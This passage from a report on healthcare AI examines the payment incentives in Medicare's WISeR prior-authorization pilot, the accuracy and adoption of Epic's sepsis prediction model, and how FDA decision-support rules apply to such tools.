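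The reversal rule gives companies little reason to avoid wrong denials, because they are paid nothing for either a reversed denial or an approval. Apart from the cost of extra reviews and the effect on its quality score, a company loses nothing by denying a doubtful request and may gain $4,171. If one wrong denial in five were reversed, CMS would have to charge the company about $16,700 per reversal, four times the payment, to make wrong denials unprofitable on average.

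The rule also depends on someone challenging the denial. A patient who can't risk a bill of several thousand dollars may give up on the treatment, which leaves no claim to appeal. The company then keeps its payment, even if the denial was wrong, unless the doctor successfully resubmits the request. The Lokken plaintiffs' figures have the same gap, because no one knows how appeals would have turned out for the patients who didn't file them.

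The quality multiplier gives the company some reason to be accurate, because a lower score reduces every payment that quarter. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom would lose 10% of its income, so extra wrong denials would increase its income only if they raised its total of unreversed denials by more than about 11%. The reduction doesn't grow once the score falls below 60%. CMS could still withhold payment or remove the company from the program, and these threats probably matter more than the multiplier.

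Medicare has paid reviewers for refusals before, through audits in which contractors earned contingency fees. According to DLA Piper, those audits led to many denials and a large backlog of appeals. The auditors examined claims for care that patients had already received, whereas a WISeR company can stop care before it is given. Medicare reimburses its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews and gives them no share of the savings, so they don't gain from refusing care, but they also have less reason to look hard for waste.

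### Medicare's reasons and the scale of the program

Fee-for-service payment gives doctors the opposite incentive, because they earn more when they provide more care. CMS cites estimates that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of little or no benefit. Unnecessary operations can also harm patients through pain, bleeding or infection. The agency says it chose services for WISeR that already had published coverage rules, and left out emergencies and treatment that would be dangerous to delay.

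Some evidence suggests that prior authorization can cut spending safely. After Medicare introduced it for a few outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Neither program paid its reviewers a share of savings, so this evidence supports prior authorization but not WISeR's method of paying reviewers.

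KFF expects WISeR's first-year effect to be modest. In 2024 about 207,500 people in traditional Medicare received one of the listed services in the six states, out of 6.4 million enrolled there. (KFF's list included two services that CMS later postponed, but they accounted for less than 1% of the spending.)

Skin substitutes are the best example of waste on the list. Nationally, they made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the listed services. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, and there had been several cases of fraud. But CMS changed how it pays for them nationwide in January 2026, and it expects that change alone to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. Relatively few of the patients who need approval under WISeR are seeking skin substitutes. Of the people who received a listed service in 2024, 86% had some kind of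 orthopedic pain treatment.

### What the released records contain

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the program and published about 1,000 pages in September. In the program's first three months, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

These numbers are large for the program's size, since 20,000 is almost a tenth of the people who used the services in all six states in a year. But one patient can have several requests, and a request can fail because of missing paperwork. CMS would also expect high denial rates if it had chosen services that doctors often provide unnecessarily. To tell whether the denials came from careful review or from the financial incentive to refuse care, independent clinicians would have to check a random sample of them, as HHS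 OIG did for Medicare Advantage.

Figures from Texas give a rare view of the human review. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there passed the first stage, and that the total approved rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests they reviewed. This suggests that they were not simply confirming the first result, and that the first stage was a poor guide to what Medicare covers. The final approval rate was still below the 90% or more that is common in Medicare Advantage, though the mix of services differs.

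The records also describe long delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Clinicians in Ohio reported patients in severe pain waiting weeks for spinal procedures. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces a second release of more than 800 pages, which includes letters from CMS confronting four of the six companies. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February, and that Zyter had sent no decision letters by the time CMS wrote to it later that month. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

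Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. The evidence of delay is better. In a Washington hospital association survey cited by Hanson, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports complaints from doctors and patients, one of whom called the trial "horrendous".

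The share of savings probably did not cause these delays. A late answer earns a company nothing and lowers its quality score, so fixing the delays would not reduce its income. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, giving up any payment for denials. The denial rates deserve more suspicion, because a company that corrected wrong denials would earn less.

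EFF also pointed to the size of the quality penalty, 5% to 10%, and to a June 2025 planning document that listed services CMS might add later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Delay would be much more dangerous for patients who need these services than for most people awaiting an injection for back pain, and adding some of them would conflict with CMS's stated aim of leaving out urgent care.

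### The ruling and the votes in Congress

In May 2026 GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the notice CMS used to announce WISeR was a rule, because it substantially affected the rights and obligations of patients and healthcare providers. Federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and CMS had not submitted this one. The ruling gave opponents a way to force a Senate vote that a filibuster couldn't block, but it did not stop the program or address whether it was good for patients.

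Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal WISeR, but on July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes this as a party-line vote. Repeal would also have needed the House's approval and the president's signature.

Opposition in the House has been less partisan. In June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR and any similar program in traditional Medicare (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The committee had backed a similar ban in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The 2026 bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so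 opponents may try again in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have responded to insurers' use of AI by requiring a clinician to make or review denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional has to decide. The tool also can't rely only on data about groups of patients, a requirement that addresses the weakness of forecasts like nH Predict's.

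Texas has since banned the use of automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona law has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial personally and use independent judgment. Maryland and Nebraska also limit how far insurers can rely on AI to refuse care.

These laws offer little help to the patients in either case. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, including UnitedHealthcare's plans, and states don't regulate coverage decisions in traditional Medicare. A Texan with ordinary private insurance may have a state right to a human decision, but one waiting for a WISeR approval depends on the program's own rules. States also can't regulate many large employers' health plans, because the employers pay the claims themselves.

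A clinician's signature is also a weak safeguard if the clinician has no time to think. In *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account, saying the system did not use AI and only checked claims for common, inexpensive tests after patients had received them. On either account, the process would satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's signature. Regulators would learn more from the time each reviewer spent, how often reviewers overruled the software, and whether anyone's pay or job depended on the decision.

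## The Epic sepsis score

A weak tool can also spread widely when its vendor earns nothing from the decisions it influences. Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of EHRs, gives hospitals a score that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version when independent researchers found it much less accurate than Epic had reported.

### Sepsis and the first model

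In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, and contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. An early warning could therefore save lives, provided it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis.

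Epic built its first model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where p is the probability of sepsis, each x is a fact from the record, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, and each b is the weight that the model gives to that fact. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure discourages large weights, so the model is less likely to learn accidents of its training data. The EHR recalculates the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the alert threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

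The way Epic defined sepsis was a bigger problem than the formula. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a kidney specialist who helped test the model, objects to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways, and clinicians sometimes miss it. These labels train a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

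The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The score may then rise at 2:15 because of the order, and she gets an alert for a condition she already suspects. Billing labels also vary with how intensively hospitals code diagnoses, so some hospitals may have supplied too many cases labeled as sepsis, although no one has shown that this distorted Epic's training data.

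### The Michigan test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model that they knew of. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. They required clinical signs of sepsis rather than relying on billing codes alone, and found sepsis in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

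At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score's sensitivity was 33% (843/2,552), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843/6,971). Even if staff had responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess about eight flagged patients (6,971/843) to find one with sepsis.

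Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 hospitalizations for each patient the alert might have helped. Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 as patients clinicians might otherwise have missed. Both readings are fair. A hospital with enough nurses might accept 38 assessments for a chance to treat one dangerous infection sooner, but it would need to know that number before deciding.

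### Results at nine other hospitals

A single teaching hospital might be unusual, so a later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network from 2020 to 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One likely reason is that sepsis is harder to pick out among patients who are all very ill.

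*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for each hospital. The AUC was 0.72 at the two hospitals where fewer than 5% of patients had sepsis, but 0.54 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, at the two with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it.

Patel and colleagues combined these results with two Michigan studies and estimated an overall AUC of 0.65. The estimate covers 922,754 hospitalizations, but nine of the eleven sets of results come from one network, and the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so some patients probably count twice. Still, all eleven results were below Epic's range.

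### Scores issued before treatment began

Even an AUC of 0.63 counts some warnings that came too late in the model's favor. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

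| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so the alerts in the last row identified it no more often than picking patients at random would have. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that the model relied on signs in the data that clinicians already suspected sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024).

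The method may have been somewhat harsh on the model. For a patient with sepsis, the period before the first order often lasted only a few hours. A patient without sepsis who never had such an order could collect scores for a whole stay, typically three or four days, and so had more chances to reach a high one. This may be why the AUC fell below 0.5. The model is still unlikely to be a good early warning system, because it looked excellent as soon as the researchers included data from after treatment began.

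### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 test was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals must do. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one.

This addresses the complaint about false alarms but not the one about accuracy. Michigan did use a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of sepsis cases, would have missed more. The AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

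Epic's better argument is about definitions. Singh himself said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Dutta and colleagues cite another study that defined sepsis by billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. So Epic's figures were probably an honest measure of how well the model predicted which patients would be billed for sepsis, but a hospital that took them as a measure of early warning would have been badly misled.

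The company also cited patient outcomes, telling Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after they adopted the model (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*). These are before-and-after comparisons, and greater attention to sepsis leads doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no lives are saved.

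Epic (2021), a randomized trial in an emergency department, is stronger evidence. It reports that the warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the extra staff attention may explain part of the benefit. Even a mediocre score can help if it prompts someone to look at a patient who has been waiting for hours.

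### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked decline in organ function.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Dutta and colleagues ran a retrained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that Epic supplies, without local retraining,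 at Tufts Medicine.

| Study | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | PPV | Patients flagged per sepsis case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

The new model is clearly better, but comparing AUCs of 0.63 and 0.92 exaggerates the improvement. The newer studies include people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to recognise as low-risk. At Mass General Brigham, they made up 68% of encounters, and the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. Wong and colleagues ran the old model on the same patients as the new one, and its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84. In that fairer comparison, the new model's PPV was roughly double the old model's.

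It also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, accuracy held up before orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, but the AUC dropped to 0.75 before the first lactate test.

Staff see alerts throughout a stay, which the AUC for a whole stay doesn't reflect, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. The hourly AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff, but in a simulation of this practice the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert can suppress a later correct one. The four-system study found higher hourly accuracy, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85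 over a 12-hour period, so the size of the drop depends on the hospital and the method.

Epic also advises against relying on the new model's scores in the first hour after arrival if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that time, so the study excluded them.

Sepsis-3 is a better label than billing codes, but it still depends on clinicians, because researchers identify suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. The definition can also identify sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. At Mass General Brigham, the typical warning came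 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition, which may be later than a careful doctor would want.

### Whether patients did better

None of the three studies of the new version measured whether it saves lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) estimates this effect for Epic's model in one health system. After clinicians began to see the scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, while a statistical model predicted that 1.82% would have died without the scores. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted.

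The difference in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts alone. It equals a third of all expected deaths in the hospital, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Something else must have changed, or the predicted number of deaths was too high. Antibiotic use fell, which is some reassurance that the alerts did not cause widespread unneeded treatment.

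Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital system, reports in HIMSS's *Sepsis case study* (2024) that it saved 112 additional lives in 2023 by combining Epic's model with remote nurses. Its measure divides actual deaths by the number expected from patients' recorded illnesses, so recording more illnesses can improve the result even if no fewer patients die. The nurses may also account for much of the benefit.

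### Sepsis tools from other companies

Other sepsis tools have stronger published results, though the developers often produced those results themselves. The best known is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed and Bayesian Health sells. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes its main evaluation, a two-year study of patients at five hospitals. Among sepsis patients whom the tool had flagged before they received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

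Suchi Saria, the study's senior researcher, founded Bayesian Health, and she and some of her colleagues stood to gain from the tool's success. The study also compared only patients who had alerts, and it did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded. They may have responded faster on quieter wards or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. The study is good evidence that quick responses are associated with better survival, but weaker evidence that the software caused the difference.

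In April 2024 the FDA authorized its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis. It combines vital signs and routine laboratory results with blood markers of infection and inflammation, and places patients in one of four risk groups. The company's researchers and their partners reported an AUC of 0.81 at hospitals that had not supplied training data. The tool is for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having an infection, so it answers a narrower question than Epic's score, which monitors everyone. Its AUC doesn't show that it would do better at Epic's task. (Whether a sepsis alert needs FDA authorization at all is a separate legal question.)

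Hospitals can also use simple scores that add up a few abnormal signs and that doctors can calculate by hand. In a study using data from 2019 and 2020, Epic's first model missed more cases than some of these scores and flagged cases later, although it was more accurate at its highest thresholds, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

### Payments to hospitals that adopted Epic's tools

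Epic says it doesn't charge for the sepsis model. No public evidence suggests that Epic earns money from alerts, antibiotics or sepsis bills, or that a drug maker sponsored the score. The payments that attracted attention went from Epic to the hospitals.

In July 2021 Casey Ross reported in STAT that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The payments came from the Honor Roll, a program Epic began in 2017. Epic replied that the program is voluntary and that participants needed some early warning model for sepsis but could use another vendor's or their own. But Epic's model was free and already in the EHR, so it was surely the easiest way for most participants to meet the requirement.

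Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told STAT that Epic promotes its algorithms by citing how many hospitals use them. If Epic also pays hospitals to adopt them, those numbers are weaker evidence that the tools work. An executive who hears that hundreds of other hospitals use a score may reasonably assume that some of them tested it.

Michigan Medicine, one of the recipients, received $440,000 in 2018 as credit towards future Epic invoices, according to the University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018). The notice attributes the award to a range of improvements and doesn't mention sepsis. Three years later, researchers there published the most damaging study of the model, so the credit evidently did not prevent criticism.

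The payments continued in 2026, when FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia received $418,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*. The program now has eight broad categories, such as patient experience and data exchange, and none is specifically about sepsis. How much of any grant depended on a sepsis model is not public.

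Some hospitals that supply evidence about the model are also on the 2026 list, including Ochsner and Cleveland's MetroHealth. In the four-system study, the model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth. Readers should know about the financial connection, though it doesn't suggest that anyone slanted the results, since the study openly reported false alarms.

### Bundling and limits on scrutiny

Epic had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025. A hospital that already uses Epic's EHR can turn on the sepsis score without a new contract. A rival has to sell its tool against a free one, connect it to the EHR and persuade staff to use it, so even a clearly better product may lose. Wachter's *Damn it, they're good* describes a broader contest of this kind between AI start-ups and EHR vendors, with Epic at its centre.

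Epic also runs the marketplace where other companies offer software to its customers. Singh argued that a company should face more scrutiny if it both controls the marketplace and develops its own models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Researchers without access to an Epic hospital could not see the model's full formula, inputs or accuracy figures. Epic disputed that the model was secret, saying that customers could see all three, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). Researchers inside an Epic hospital could test the model, but they couldn't publish proprietary details and might worry about damaging their employer's relationship with Epic, according to an account of STAT's reporting in Gulf News Blog's *Health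 record company pays hospitals* (2021).

Customers could see the formula, but they couldn't tell from it how well the score worked on their own patients. To find that out, a hospital has to validate the score locally, which requires analysts, time and an agreed definition of sepsis. Some hospitals told STAT that refining the model had taken at least a year.

### A vendor with little to lose

The sepsis score is not a case of profit from treatment, because Epic was not paid more when the score produced more alerts. The hospitals that bought from Epic also had little reason to want false alerts, since unnecessary tests and nursing time come out of the single payment they receive for a patient's stay. A false alert does not raise that payment, although a sepsis diagnosis can.

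The case looks more like a mistake in training that market pressure was too weak to correct quickly. Fixing the model took engineering time but did not reduce Epic's revenue. Epic's new version addressed the main criticisms, including the billing label, within about a year and a half of the Michigan study. Bad publicity may have hastened the change, though Epic could already have been working on it.

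Epic still had a commercial stake in adoption. A free sepsis score makes its EHR more attractive and leaves less room for competitors, and it can do both even if it predicts sepsis poorly. Harm to patients is harder to establish. The model's missed cases and false alarms are well documented, but clinicians treated many of the missed patients anyway, and no study has counted any deaths or unneeded antibiotics the model caused.

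More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, about three years after the new one came out, according to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. These organisations were paying Epic for the EHR whichever version of the score they used, and some may have lacked the staff to retrain and test a replacement.

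## What US device and disclosure rules ask of vendors

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis score before outsiders published a test of it. Two US federal agencies can question a vendor earlier. The FDA reviews medical devices, which include some software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified EHRs, and since January 2025 they have required vendors to disclose who funded a predictive tool. But Congress has excluded much decision support from FDA oversight, and ONC's disclosure requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

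### The four criteria for non-device software

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Vendors can sell this non-device CDS without FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exclusion, sets out the law's four criteria, all of which software must meet to qualify for the exclusion.

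1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
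4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Whether software counts as a device can depend on how often its input is measured. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that uses them is a device. Software that advises patients or their families also remains a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

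A vendor decides whether its product meets the criteria. The FDA doesn't have to agree before the product goes on sale, but it can object later. The health secretary can also return a type of software to device regulation after finding, with public comment, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without first asking for public comment. Under the older version, software was a device if it gave the clinician one selected answer instead of a list of options. When only one answer was medically sensible, a vendor seemed to need to add options that nobody should choose to avoid device status. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that a single answer still fails the recommendation criterion. However, the FDA now intends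 not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It can withdraw this policy, called enforcement discretion, without a change in the law.

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. As National Law Review points out, the agency has not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The vendor therefore judges first, and a vendor with a sponsor has a reason to conclude that only the sponsor's drug is appropriate. Under a strict reading, the policy doesn't apply when several drugs are acceptable, and advertisements had most of their effect on models in such cases in the Mount Sinai experiment. But a vendor can meet the criterion in those cases with a prioritized list that could put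 the sponsor's drug first.

The FDA also relaxed its view of risk scores. In 2022 it said that any software that gave a probability or score for a specific disease was a device. It has dropped that statement and does not intend to enforce the rules against, for example, a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA gives no cut-off between these two cases.

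The FDA's position on urgent decisions has hardly changed. In 2022 urgency counted against software under the recommendation criterion. It now counts mainly under the independent-review criterion, because a clinician who must act at once has no time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA also expects automation bias to be stronger under time pressure. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. On January 29 the FDA reissued the guidance to delete leftover references to urgency on two pages, but several of its examples still count urgency under both criteria.

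To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs and how to obtain it
- how it reaches its recommendations, what data the developers used and how well it did in validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

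Vendors can now describe the method in a general summary, and the FDA warns against overloading the reader. A vendor could supply all of these items without disclosing who paid for the software, who owns it or who chose its alert threshold.

### How far the guidance loosened oversight

Lawyers who advise health technology companies disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes an approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* goes further and says the FDA has backed away from considering automation bias and urgency. That overstates the change, since the agency still considers both under its independent review criterion. The law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift, and Cooley calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was sometimes too strict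 with low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

The lawyers disagree partly because they have different software in mind. Almost nothing changed for X-ray analysis, heart monitoring and emergency alarms, but many vendors of software that recommends drugs or scores long-term risk can now skip a review that the 2022 guidance called for. A drug maker might well sponsor software of this second kind, so the change matters more where the developer has a commercial stake in treatment than it does for medical software as a whole.

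The guidance doesn't explain how the criteria apply to language models. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper's framework rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber supports that approach but wants software that falls outside the device definition to stay outside it. Neither measure of risk accounts for the vendor's income. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

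### The test applied to five tools

The table gives the likely result for five kinds of tool under the current guidance. Only the sepsis result comes directly from an FDA example.

| Tool | Main reason | Subject to FDA review? |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid treatment menu | Gives clinicians a list of options for a decision that isn't urgent | Probably not |
| Sepsis alert | Points to one diagnosis and calls for urgent action | Yes |
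| Literature answer tool | Gives clinicians sources that they can check | Probably not, if they really can check them |
| AI scribe | Does administrative work | No, unless it also suggests diagnoses or treatment |
| Insurer's length-of-stay tool | Informs payment, not treatment | Probably not |

Practice Fusion's pain alert used pain scores and diagnoses from the record and offered an alphabetical list of treatments. Most of its parts resemble examples on the FDA's list of non-device CDS, such as a prompt to assess pain before discharge or a list of treatment options. A vendor selling it today would still have to explain the basis for the menu, which would be hard to do honestly because the menu departed from the CDC guideline and the drug labels. But the vendor would write the explanation itself, and no regulator would read it before launch. A menu that followed the guideline would be easier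 to justify, even if an opioid maker had paid for it.

Drug law might still apply to such a menu. The FDA's guidance does not address the labeling rules for decision support distributed by or on behalf of a drug maker. A sponsored alert could therefore be exempt from the device rules but still subject to the rules on drug promotion.

Sepsis alerts are the clearest case, because the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as an example of a device. A sepsis score may also count as a device because of its inputs, since the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. Hospitals had still been running Epic's model for years when the FDA first authorized an AI tool for sepsis, which was made by another company. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA doesn't pursue every product it considers a device.

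Whether a literature answer tool such as OpenEvidence is a device depends largely on its references. The FDA's list of non-device CDS includes software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed articles. An answer about which blood thinner to prescribe goes further, because the model interprets the articles, but the tool may still qualify as non-device CDS if the clinician can check the basis for the answer. A list of references may not be enough. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments is a device because users can't see the full study reports or tell which studies best match the patient. An answer tool that relies on paywalled articles could also leave users unable to see the full reports. Covington notes that the FDA has not directly addressed medical chatbots for clinicians, so vendors have to judge for themselves. Selling advertisements beside the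 answers does not affect whether a tool is a device.

AI scribes mostly fall outside the test. The Cures Act separately excludes software for administrative support, including billing, and the FDA has indicated that some clinical documentation tools belong in that group, according to Covington. A scribe that records a COPD diagnosis the doctor has just made is doing administrative work. If it suggested COPD based on the patient's cough and smoking history, it would be providing decision support and would have to meet the four criteria.

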